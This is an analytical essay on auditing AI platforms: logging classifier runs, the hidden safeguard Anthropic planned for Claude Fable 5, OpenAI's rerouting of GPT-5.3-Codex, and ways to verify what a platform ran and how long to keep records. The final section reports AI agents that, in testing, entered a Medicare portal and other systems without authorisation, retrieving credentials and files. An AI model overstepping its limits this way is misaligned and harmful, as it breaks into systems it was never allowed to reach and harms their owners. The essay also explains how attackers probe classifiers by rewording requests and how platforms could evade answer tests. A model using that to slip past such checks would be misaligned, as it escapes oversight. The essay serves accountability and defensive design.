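Six fields would be enough to tell these cases apart. Here is an entry with invented values for the check on the reply in which the accounting firm's model asked to send the email:

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | request 7c20, check 2 of 2 | Which request was this, and is another entry missing? |
| Classifier and version | cyber classifier, version 14 | Did the classifier change when the results did? |
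| What it read | the whole reply, including the tool call | Which content could have triggered it? |
| Result | no flag | Did the content pass, and if not, in which category was it flagged? |
| Action taken | none | Did the platform change what the user received? |
| Time | 2 April 2026, 10:02:14 | Did the check finish before the email went out? |

The platform should log every run of the classifier, including those that pass. The count in each entry's identifier lets the operator notice if an entry is missing. A check that failed to run should have its own result, as in OpenAI's moderation scores. The classifier needs a version number separate from the model's because the platform can update either one alone.

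A reference to the content is enough. An entry such as "Invoice file, page 2" would let the firm find the content without copying the client's data into another log. It would also help the firm distinguish an employee's request from text in a document the employee had never read.

The action field should cover refusals, delays, added instructions, model switches, alerts and referrals to a person. If a person reviews the conversation later, the result needs a new entry that refers to the first. When sticky routing sends a turn to a fallback model, the entry for that turn should refer to the refusal that caused the switch. None of these values would establish misconduct. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about its alerts.

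Existing reports contain parts of this entry. Anthropic's fields for a refusal give the result and the action, and OpenAI's safety alert adds a time and identifiers for the request and response. Neither includes the classifier's version or the passage that triggered it. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since at 200 bytes per entry and two checks per request, the entries for a month of the firm's invoices would take up about 4 megabytes.

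## Should a platform tell its customers when a classifier has acted?

A record of every classifier run would take little storage, but a platform may not want to show it to customers, because people trying to get past a classifier could use it to learn which requests are caught. In 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic planned to act on some requests without clearly telling the people who sent them. OpenAI's notices came late, and Anthropic initially intended to give none.

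### OpenAI reroutes requests for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, on 5 February 2026. According to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's system card on the model's tests and safeguards, this was the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. As a precaution, it ran classifiers to detect suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills.

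Such a classifier is bound to make mistakes, because an honest request and a malicious one can have the same wording. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix the code or from someone planning to exploit it.

At first, most users got no notice of a switch. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, said that only the latest alpha (early test) version of the Codex command-line program displayed one, and that the other versions would do so within days. The API request logs showed which model had answered, but users had to look for it there.

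In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber describes how Codex suddenly became much slower on the afternoon of 12 February and gave answers that felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the responses were coming from `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The rerouting later returned, even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access. This is one person's account, but the log line fits OpenAI's description of the safeguard. A subscriber who noticed no change would have had little reason to turn on the logging.

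OpenAI acknowledged that it might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asked users to report mistakes with the `/feedback` command. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that "false triggers" were locking people out. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) lists reports from April by one user who was reorganising their own program's interface and another who was taking part in a machine learning competition. These are users' own descriptions of their work, and they don't show how common the mistakes were. OpenAI said only that it expected the safeguards to affect a very small portion of traffic.

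Some of the early checks applied to whole accounts, and OpenAI planned to replace most of them with checks on single requests. Under an account-level check, a suspicious conversation on Monday could cause a harmless request on Tuesday to be rerouted to GPT-5.2. An auditor who read only Tuesday's request would find nothing in it to explain the switch.

By the end of April, according to Vaughan, both the command-line program and the app showed notices, and Codex added an entry to its session files whenever the model changed. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes a different rule for API customers, under which they could temporarily lose access to the model. The resulting errors are more disruptive than switching models, but nobody could mistake them for poor answers.

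### Anthropic hides a safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners and put Fable 5 on general release with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and frontier AI development. The last category covers work such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them.

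Anthropic hid its safeguard for frontier AI development from users, although they could see when the other classifiers acted. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the card's original wording. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations as it wrote (steering vectors) or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

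The response fields would presumably have looked normal, with the `model` field correctly naming Fable 5 and no refusal or fallback to report. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the original policy as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the card ruled out a switch. This difference matters to an auditor because a switch can leave a trace in the log, as OpenAI's did.

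Anthropic had disclosed the policy deep in a 319-page document. A customer who read that far would have known that Anthropic limited some answers, but not whether it had limited any of the answers they received.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that criticism began within hours. On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised and called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Customers who had chosen automatic fallback on the API would start receiving reasons a few days later.

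Anthropic revised the card on 11 June and recorded the replacement in its changelog. The revised safeguards section describes the visible fallback and no longer mentions the hidden methods or the 0.03% estimate. Readers can see from the changelog that the policy changed, but to check the original estimate they need an earlier copy of the card or a quotation such as Willison's.

### What a hidden action does to an outside check

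Judging by Anthropic's estimate, the safeguard would have been hard to find. If affected requests were spread evenly over all traffic, each request would have a 0.03% chance of being affected, and a sample of 100 would have about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one.

The real traffic was concentrated. If all of the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect 0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 30% of their requests. The last two rows of this table use that assumption:

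| Sample | Chance that it contains an affected request |
|---|---|
| 100 requests, with affected traffic spread evenly | 3% |
| 1,000 requests, with affected traffic spread evenly | 26% |
| 10,000 requests, with affected traffic spread evenly | 95% |
| 100 requests from one organisation picked at random | 0.1% |
| 100 requests from an affected organisation | almost 100% |

An auditor therefore learns more by choosing the right organisation than by taking a larger sample. If the accounting firm checked all its invoice requests, it would almost certainly find nothing, and the result would not show how Anthropic treated an AI laboratory.

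These are the chances of including an affected request, not of recognising one. A weakened answer carries no label, so the auditor would have to give the same AI development tasks to Fable 5 and to a version without the safeguard, and would need to know which tasks to try. If the unrestricted version solved 80% of the tasks and the restricted one 60%, a test with about 80 tasks for each model would detect the difference roughly four times in five. Mythos 5 might serve as the unrestricted version if Anthropic left the safeguard off it, but most auditors can't get access to it.

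Outside evaluators would have been among the most affected, because a test of a model's skill at AI research consists largely of the requests that the safeguard targeted. A low score could mean that the model lacked the skill or that Anthropic had limited it. An evaluator who assumed the model lacked the skill would underestimate what the same weights could do without the safeguard, for example if Anthropic used them internally or someone stole them.

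Evaluators might also have blamed the model for the platform's action. They look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, and Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for it. An outsider who saw Fable 5 do well on ordinary programming but unexpectedly badly on training pipelines could easily have reported sandbagging.

Visible classifier actions cause far less confusion than hidden ones. Vals AI could publish two scores for Fable 5's science answers, with and without fallback, because it could see each refusal. Anyone who tested GPT-5.3-Codex and logged the responding model could remove the answers that came from GPT-5.2. A platform can give chosen evaluators a version without hidden safeguards, and Anthropic says its external evaluators test different versions of its models. But a university group that buys ordinary API access would still be subject to the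 hidden safeguards.

### The case for hiding the action

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains its reasoning. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

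Probing means rewording a request until it gets past the classifier. Suppose one rewording in 20 succeeds. If every failure produces a notice, an attacker can automate the search and know immediately when a version works. If the platform instead silently weakens the other 19 answers, the attacker has 20 plausible answers and must find the good one, perhaps by running an expensive training experiment with each. Because notices make probing easier, a classifier that triggers them must also catch the rewordings, which usually means flagging more innocent requests.

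Honest users also reword requests. Vaughan advises Codex users to state their defensive purpose first and gives a command for checking which model answered. An attacker could use the same advice and command, though Vaughan doesn't test whether the rewording helps.

There is some evidence that making a classifier's actions visible increases false positives. Goldman reports that when Anthropic reversed its policy, it warned users to expect more of them while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic also says in the revised card that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner and would improve precision later. Neither the statement Goldman reports nor that part of the card gives an error rate for the hidden or the visible version, so nobody outside Anthropic can judge how large the increase was.

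The 0.03% estimate is the share of all traffic that the safeguard would affect, so it doesn't show what share of the interventions were mistakes. If real frontier development made up only 0.01% of traffic, at least two-thirds of the interventions would have been mistakes. Anthropic could still have called those mistakes "very few" compared with its total traffic.

Secrecy is also least effective against the most capable targets. A rival laboratory can measure whether the code it receives makes training faster and compare Fable 5's suggestions with those of other models. After enough attempts, it would probably notice a deliberate limit. Hiding the safeguard would have slowed such a laboratory down, which may have some value, but a small research group that couldn't run those comparisons would have remained uncertain about the limit for much longer.

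Anthropic also cited national security, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards keep foreign adversaries from, for example, using Claude to optimise their own chips. An open refusal would also withhold that help, so this argument supports secrecy only if adversaries would find a way around an open refusal.

### The case for telling the customer

Critics' main objection was that customers could not tell a limited answer from a poor one. This matters more for customers whose requests are limited more often. Suppose that 10% of a model's ordinary answers are poor and that every limited answer is poor. If 0.03% of a customer's requests were limited, the safeguard would cause about 0.3% of that customer's poor answers. If 30% of a laboratory's requests were limited, it would cause about 81%, since every 100 requests would produce 30 limited answers and seven ordinary poor ones.

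Neither customer would know whether the safeguard had affected it. The first might waste time looking for a restriction that had never affected it, and the second might spend weeks correcting its prompts. The uncertainty would therefore have affected many more people than the safeguard did, and Anthropic's comparison of false positives leaves this out.

A hidden safeguard is also harder to correct. Codex users could report mistaken flags because they could find out that OpenAI had rerouted them. A researcher whom Anthropic had wrongly limited would have seen nothing to report, so Anthropic would have lost one of its best sources of evidence about false positives.

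This is more serious because Anthropic competes with some of the organisations it intended to limit. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy supported the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman quotes both. Their criticism doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith, but if the records are hidden, no outsider can check that a company limits only the requests it says it limits.

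Much of the anger was about the restriction itself, which visibility doesn't remove. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer would lose help with the AI part of their work. If he is right, they would lose it under a visible safeguard too, but they would know to use another model.

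On balance, the case for telling customers is stronger. A platform can make probing harder in other ways, such as limiting repeated attempts or suspending accounts, but a customer usually has no other practical way to learn that the platform has weakened an answer. Anthropic's reversal only weakly supports this view, because the company changed course under public pressure and published no new evidence about how disclosure affects security.

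### Designs between silence and full disclosure

A platform can tell customers that it has acted without revealing everything about the classifier. Four designs divide the information differently:

| Design | What the customer learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse category with each action | That the platform acted, and roughly why | That this wording failed |
| Delayed notice | The same, but later | The same, but later |
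| Regular count for each customer | How many requests the platform acted on | Little, unless the attacker controls many accounts |
| Full records for an independent auditor only | Nothing about its own requests | Nothing, if the auditor keeps the records secret |

When a classifier acts on a Fable 5 request, Anthropic currently reports a coarse category. The category doesn't identify the triggering passage, so an attacker has to guess which part of the request to change. The attacker still learns whether each attempt failed, so this makes probing only slightly harder. The category is enough for most customers, because they can rerun the request on another model or exclude it from their results.

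A delayed notice slows an attacker who learns from one attempt before making the next. If success takes 20 attempts, a one-day delay lengthens the search from a few minutes to about 20 days. But an attacker could send all 20 versions at once and read the notices the next day, so the delay works only if the platform also limits repeated attempts. How much the delay harms customers depends on the task. The accounting firm could correct a monthly accuracy report a day later, but it couldn't recall an email that its agent had written with a weakened model. Evaluators could wait for the notices before publishing a score.

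With a monthly count of classifier actions, the firm would have known to investigate the classifier when the share of correct invoices fell, even without knowing which invoices were involved. An evaluator could run a whole test from a separate account, and a count of zero would mean that the platform reported no interference. But an attacker could also use separate accounts, testing one wording in each to learn which ones trigger the classifier. The platform could prevent this by reporting small numbers only as "fewer than ten", but the evaluator could then no longer tell whether the count was zero. A figure for the whole platform, such as Anthropic's 0.03%, would help neither the firm nor the evaluator, because it doesn't show how often the classifier acted on a particular customer's account.

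Of the four options, giving an independent auditor full records is the best way to check the platform's own claims. The auditor could draw 300 interventions at random and have experts judge each one. If they found 15 mistakes, the error rate across all interventions would probably be between 3% and 8%. The auditor could also check whether the interventions matched the platform's announced targets. To look for actions missing from the records, the auditor would also need a sample of the remaining requests and some technical evidence of how the platform had processed them. The terms of access matter as much as the records, since METR and Redwood could see only what OpenAI agreed to provide.

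An auditor's report comes too late to help a customer who has received a weakened answer, so audits should supplement notices to customers rather than replace them. A sensible default is to notify the customer immediately, giving a broad category, and keep full records for an auditor. If a platform believes an immediate notice would defeat a particular safeguard, it could show the auditor its evidence and delay the notice for a period announced in advance.

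## How could a platform prove what it ran?

If a platform reported every classifier run, its customers would have more information but no better way to check it. The platform would be recording its own operations, as a harness does, and a harness can write a false log that passes every integrity check. A customer can't put a second writer inside the platform's servers, so the platform has to either supply evidence that it couldn't easily fake or let an outsider inspect those servers.

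In theory, there are four technical ways to show what a platform ran: signed receipts, statistical tests of the answers, hardware that signs a statement about its software, and mathematical proofs of the computation. Each gives a stronger guarantee about the model's answer than the one before, but this order doesn't hold for classifiers.

### Signed receipts

A signed receipt is a short record that the platform returns with each reply and signs with its private key. This one, with invented values, covers the reply in which the accounting firm's model asked to send the email:

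| Field | Value | Can the firm check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt number | 3,118 for this customer | Yes, because the numbers should have no gaps |
| Request received | fingerprint | Yes, from its own copy |
| Prompt actually run | one fingerprint for the firm's messages, one for the platform's instructions | Only the first |
| Model | exact version | No |
| Classifiers | request check, no flag; reply check, no flag; cyber classifier, version 14 | No |
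| Reply | fingerprint | Yes, from its own copy |
| Tokens | 1,900 in, 85 out | Roughly, and against the bill |

To verify the receipt, the firm checks the signature with the platform's public key, recomputes the fingerprints of the request and the reply, and confirms that the number follows the previous one.

The prompt needs two fingerprints, one for the firm's messages and one for the text the platform adds. The firm doesn't have the platform's text, so it couldn't check a single fingerprint of the whole prompt. With separate fingerprints, it could confirm that the model received its messages unaltered and notice if the platform's instructions changed between May and June. The platform could mix a secret random number into its own part, so that nobody can test guesses about the wording, and keep the same number until the wording changes.

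The firm can then compare a month's receipts with its bill. If the receipts add up to 12 million input tokens and the bill lists 13 million, a million tokens have no receipt. If the receipts show a cheaper fallback model for 1,000 requests and the bill shows full price for them, either the receipts or the bill is wrong. This comparison helps because a platform loses money if it leaves requests off the bill. But the same company writes both records, and a classifier run that the platform doesn't charge for won't appear on any bill.

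The signature proves only that the platform made the statement, not that the statement is true. The firm still has to trust the platform about the model and the classifiers, the fields it most wants to verify. The receipt still has some value because the platform can't later change its account. If a leaked document or a lawsuit reveals a third classifier, the firm has signed evidence that the platform made a false statement.

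Receipts take little storage or computing time. *Notarized Agents* measured a similar signed and encrypted record at 467 bytes, and a laptop took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 to check it. But platforms don't issue receipts. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reviewed the monitoring services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found none that signs or chains its records of individual model calls. Amazon comes closest with signed digests of its CloudTrail logs, which cover the delivery of API events but not the prompts and replies.

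### Testing the answers for a different model

A customer can also look for evidence in the answers, without the platform's help. Models differ in their choice of words, so a customer with enough answers can often tell that some came from another model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for a platform that sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model. The tester needs the weights of the model that the platform claims to run, and uses them to score each answer:

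z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is the surprise of each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives that token. H is the expected surprise at that point in the text, and σ² is the variance. An answer that the claimed model could easily have written scores near 0.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Honest platforms set it differently, which shifts every score, so the test picks the temperature that centres the whole batch's scores on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, a batch of 200 honest answers would contain about 0.3 such answers on average. The test allows five to eight, depending on the model and the type of request, because honest platforms also use other settings that make unusual answers more common.

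Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) that honestly served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. In simulated audits of 200 requests, no endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. When they replaced 10% of the claimed model's answers in a batch with real answers from other models, the median detection rate was 99% across 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip.

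The test rarely detected one combination, in which the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served by its developer with long answers and default settings. It raised an alarm in at most 7% of those audits, even when a quarter of the answers were replaced. When another provider served the same release, the test detected 10% replacement in 69% of audits. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a platform did not substitute a close relative of the claimed model, and a platform is likely to have such a model available.

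The test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This suggests that the test can detect hidden instructions, at least when the platform adds them to every request. However, a flag doesn't identify the cause.

The accounting firm couldn't use this test on a model whose weights are private. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that needs only the text of replies to prepared questions, which it compares with reference answers. In trials with 17 commercial APIs, when a substitute model answered 30% of requests, the test detected it in 85% of cases on average, with 1.7% false alarms. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed by a sufficient margin. The number of questions needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests affected, so detecting a 3% substitution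 would take about ten times as many. A platform that recognised the prepared questions could evade detection by sending them all to the right model. Mei and colleagues reduce that risk by using ordinary prompts.

A customer who only wants to know whether a model has changed doesn't need its weights or reference answers from other models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two first words are almost exactly equally likely, because even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one of them more likely. The tester sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, keeps those that produce more than one answer, and sends each of these 50 times to establish the normal pattern. A routine check then needs only three new answers per prompt.

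Three answers to a single prompt are not enough to tell whether a model has changed. If the model is evenly split between two words, all three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), which would make an unchanged model look changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average over five prompts. In tests on nine open models with known alterations, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time.

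They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A change counted as lasting only if one pattern held for at least four days and then another held for at least four days. One of the eight matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said the provider had redirected an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. Nobody has confirmed the other seven. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first word. It also can't detect a substitution that was already in place when monitoring began.

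However much data they use, none of the three tests can detect a classifier that reads a request and lets it pass, because the answer is the same as if the classifier had never run. Rare interventions are nearly as hard to detect. A customer who monitors an endpoint with prompts of one or two letters won't trigger a cyber classifier, and could see no change while the platform rerouted every request about software flaws.

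### Hardware that signs for its software

Some processors can run a program in memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and can sign a statement that identifies the program. Engineers call the second feature remote attestation. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, use it in a system named Omega, which runs agents and their model on AMD processors and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. The design works like this:

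1. As the protected machine starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of the first program it loads. That program takes the fingerprints of the firmware and the supervising software before they run.
2. The customer sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the fingerprint of the first program, a fingerprint of the graphics chip's own signed report, and the fingerprint of a new public key.
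3. The customer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares all the software fingerprints with the expected ones. The random number rules out an old report.
4. The customer and the software agree on an encryption key, using the public key in the report. From then on, only the software that the customer has just checked can read the requests.
5. With each result, Omega returns another report, which covers the request, the customer's policy, the result, the model and any added weights.

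The customer can then confirm which software and weights produced a reply, but still has to trust the chipmaker. The guarantee doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify the exchange of messages, assuming that the chips' own attestation works. A matching fingerprint also means little unless somebody has read the software it belongs to.

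Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds and checking the model took 15.6, but a customer can reuse most of those results. Each request and result added about 0.2 seconds. The graphics chip's protected mode slowed text generation by less than 3%. A whole step of an agent's work took 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which isolate programs less strongly. These delays are modest, but they were measured with an 8-billion-parameter model on a single chip. Platforms spread their largest models over many chips, and the experiment didn't measure how much attestation would slow those models. The prototype also lacked the design's hardware barrier between agents and the supervising software, and the measurements left out the design's chain of fingerprints at startup.

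In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question about classifiers. They tried to let an agent's developer prove that a named safety check had run on a reply. The developer puts the published check, and a program that all the agent's messages pass through, into a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment that Amazon sells to cloud customers. The user receives a signed document with fingerprints of the code and the reply. Verification caught all ten attempts to alter the check's code, all 100 altered documents and all 100 altered replies. Running in the enclave made responses and checks 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01.

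However, both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the model behind one of the checks, Llama Guard 3, ran on outside services. The signed document proves that the developer's program called those services, but not what they did with the text. The document would be the same even if OpenAI ran five classifiers on each request to GPT-5.1. Jin and colleagues also warn against treating the document as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study a published check and learn to get past it.

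Amazon's service lets customers attest their own programs, which is different from a platform attesting the software that serves its models. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on confidential inference as an example of keeping inputs and weights secret, not of showing customers what ran.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chipmaker. The platform publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a fingerprint. For each reply, it computes a proof that these weights, this prompt and this random seed produce this text. The customer can check the proof without running the model and, if it is a zero-knowledge proof, without learning the weights. The platform has to commit to the seed in advance, because otherwise it could generate ten replies and prove the one it preferred.

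Zero-knowledge proofs are difficult to use here because they have to account for the model's arithmetic, and a large model performs billions of operations for every token. Jin and colleagues call them "prohibitive" compared with attested hardware, though they give no figure. For illustration, if proving a reply took 1,000 times as long as generating it, the proof for a two-second reply would take about 33 minutes.

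A customer could ask for proofs of a random sample of requests, chosen after the platform has signed its receipts. As with the sampled emails earlier, 300 proofs would probably be enough to catch a platform that named the wrong model on 1% of its receipts. At the same assumed overhead, proving 300 of the firm's 10,000 monthly requests would take 30 times as much computing as answering all 10,000. Sampling therefore makes the method conceivable for a serious dispute, but not for routine use.

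Even a proof that added no overhead would show only where the answer came from. It would expose a substituted model or an altered prompt, but it would still be valid if a separate classifier read the same request on another server.

### Receipts from the services an agent contacts

Outside services can supply a record that the platform doesn't write. In the scheme from *Notarized Agents*, the mail service would sign a receipt for the accounting firm's email that contains the type of action, fingerprints of the input and output, the status and the time. The service would encrypt the receipt for the firm using a key in the agent's signed access token, so the agent couldn't have it encrypted for someone else.

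This is particularly useful for tools that the platform runs on its own servers. If the platform reports one search of a company database but the database's owner has signed two receipts, the firm knows that the platform's report is incomplete. A service could backdate receipts after someone steals its key, so the firm relies on the time at which the scheme's public log added each receipt, not the time the service wrote in it.

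*Notarized Agents* acknowledges that an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and that a service can collude with the operator. A log could also return only ten of 20 matching receipts, and those ten would pass every check, so a firm that needs all of them has to search several logs or download a whole one. No service had adopted the protocol when the paper appeared, and none had much reason to. The paper suggests that regulators could require receipts and receive a copy that they can decrypt without the owner's help.

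For classifiers, these receipts offer nothing. A classifier that runs inside the platform doesn't contact an outside service, so there is nobody to sign.

### Inspection by an auditor under confidentiality

A platform that wants to keep its classifiers secret from attackers can still show them to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can read the source code, list every program that receives customers' text, and compare the platform's internal logs with the receipts it has issued. They can also repeat a sample of requests on a trusted copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention one such method, Token-DiFR, which compares the platform's output with a reference run that uses the same random seed. Repeating a request takes about as much computation as answering it once, far less than producing a cryptographic proof.

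An auditor can check a log without reading every customer's conversations. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each log entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of 1,000 can receive just those three keys. The auditor can confirm that the other 997 are unaltered without reading their contents, although details such as the tool's name and the time remain visible. This works only while both sides cooperate, because a court that orders the platform to hand over the key for a whole batch would expose every entry in it. The auditor should also be the one to choose the entries, and should do so after the platform has committed to the log. Otherwise the platform could offer three harmless ones.

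The customer must still trust the auditor's competence and independence, and the terms of access can be narrow, as they were for METR and Redwood. An inspection also covers only the software that the auditor saw. The platform could add a classifier the following week without the auditor or the customer knowing.

### Could a platform show that no unreported classifier ran?

Customers may be asking for proof that no hidden classifier changed the answer, or for proof that none ran at all.

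| Evidence | No hidden change to the answer | No hidden classifier at all |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts | Platform's word only | Platform's word only |
| Tests of answers | Can reveal frequent changes, can't rule out rare ones | No |
| Attested hardware, software unread | No | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, for that reply | No |
| Receipts from outside services | No | No |
| Confidential inspection | For the software inspected | For the software inspected |
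| Attested hardware running inspected software | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, for any classifier that reads the text |

Only the option in the last row meets the second demand, and it combines three of the remedies. The platform would run all software that handles readable text, including its classifiers, inside attested hardware. An auditor would read the source code, build the software from it, and publish the resulting fingerprint with a list of the classifiers. The customer would check the fingerprint and encrypt each request so that only this software could read it. The software would sign the receipts with a key that never leaves the protected memory.

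A classifier outside the hardware would receive only encrypted text, and one inside would be part of the code that the auditor had read. A receipt listing two classifier runs would also become evidence that there were only two, because the auditor would know that the code writes an entry for every run. The auditor would have to look especially for code that sends readable text elsewhere, since one such line would defeat the arrangement.

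Some gaps would remain, because the platform could still run a classifier on information that the encryption doesn't hide, such as the account, time and length of a request. Staff could also no longer read conversations for abuse monitoring unless the inspected software released them, and each release would need an entry. Every new version of a classifier would have a new fingerprint, so when responding to a new attack, the platform would have to either wait for the auditor to inspect the new version or use it immediately and tell customers that it was still awaiting inspection.

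No public demonstration of this combination appears to exist. Bodea and colleagues attested a small model and the software around it, but they did not try to show that no other program had read a request. Jin and colleagues proved that a chosen check had run, but their proof did not cover the companies that served the models. The parts work separately on a small scale with tolerable overhead. The missing experiment is for a large platform to put its own classifiers inside the hardware and let an outsider read the code.

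## How long should records be kept, and who should be able to read them?

The accounting firm should keep its records, including receipts and reconciled logs, long enough that they still exist when someone discovers that an agent did something wrong. Dates from several 2026 incidents show how long that discovery can take.

### How late do people find out?

The best-documented delay comes from Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the agent's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, the agent struggled to find the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics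 Reporting Service. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that the access was unauthorised and apologises for its response.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The dates below are in Australian time. Other accounts date the agent's entry to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

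| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

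OpenAI already knew for at least 29 of the 83 days before the email. Keeping records longer would not have shortened that part of the delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

Other discoveries took longer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that OpenAI found on 29 September that its agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June and accessed non-public data on bushfires. The delay was 91 to 120 days, depending on the day in June. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* credits OpenAI's new measures with getting a warning to the state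 within 48 hours, but that counts from when OpenAI found the access.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during security tests dating back to April. The disclosure therefore came 91 to 120 days after the earliest breach, though Anthropic must have found the breach somewhat sooner.

The break-in at Hugging Face was discovered much faster. OpenAI linked its own agents to it about a week after it ended, when Hugging Face was already investigating. An intrusion that nobody notices at the time may stay hidden until somebody rereads old records.

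### Would the records still have existed?

By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs on API customers for up to 30 days, and the EU's AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The records in these cases came from the companies' own training and testing, so neither rule governed them. The table shows what would have happened to an operator's or platform's records under each rule if an ordinary customer's agent had done the same things.

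| Incident | Age when found | Deleted after 30 days | Deleted after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About a week | Still there | Still there |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | Gone | Still there |
| New South Wales website | 91 to 120 days | Gone | Still there |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | Up to 91 to 120 days | Probably gone | Still there |
| Anything from November 2025 that OpenAI finds in October 2026 | 10 to 11 months | Gone | Gone |

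OpenAI is doing a search like the one in the last row. Kwon told the hearing that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If records were kept for only six months, a review in early October could have reached back only to early April.

These delays are also a biased sample, because they include only incidents that someone has found. If an agent misused a website last winter and nobody has noticed, the delay in finding that incident is already longer than most in the table. Six months of records would have been enough for the four known cases, but is therefore still weak evidence that nothing happened.

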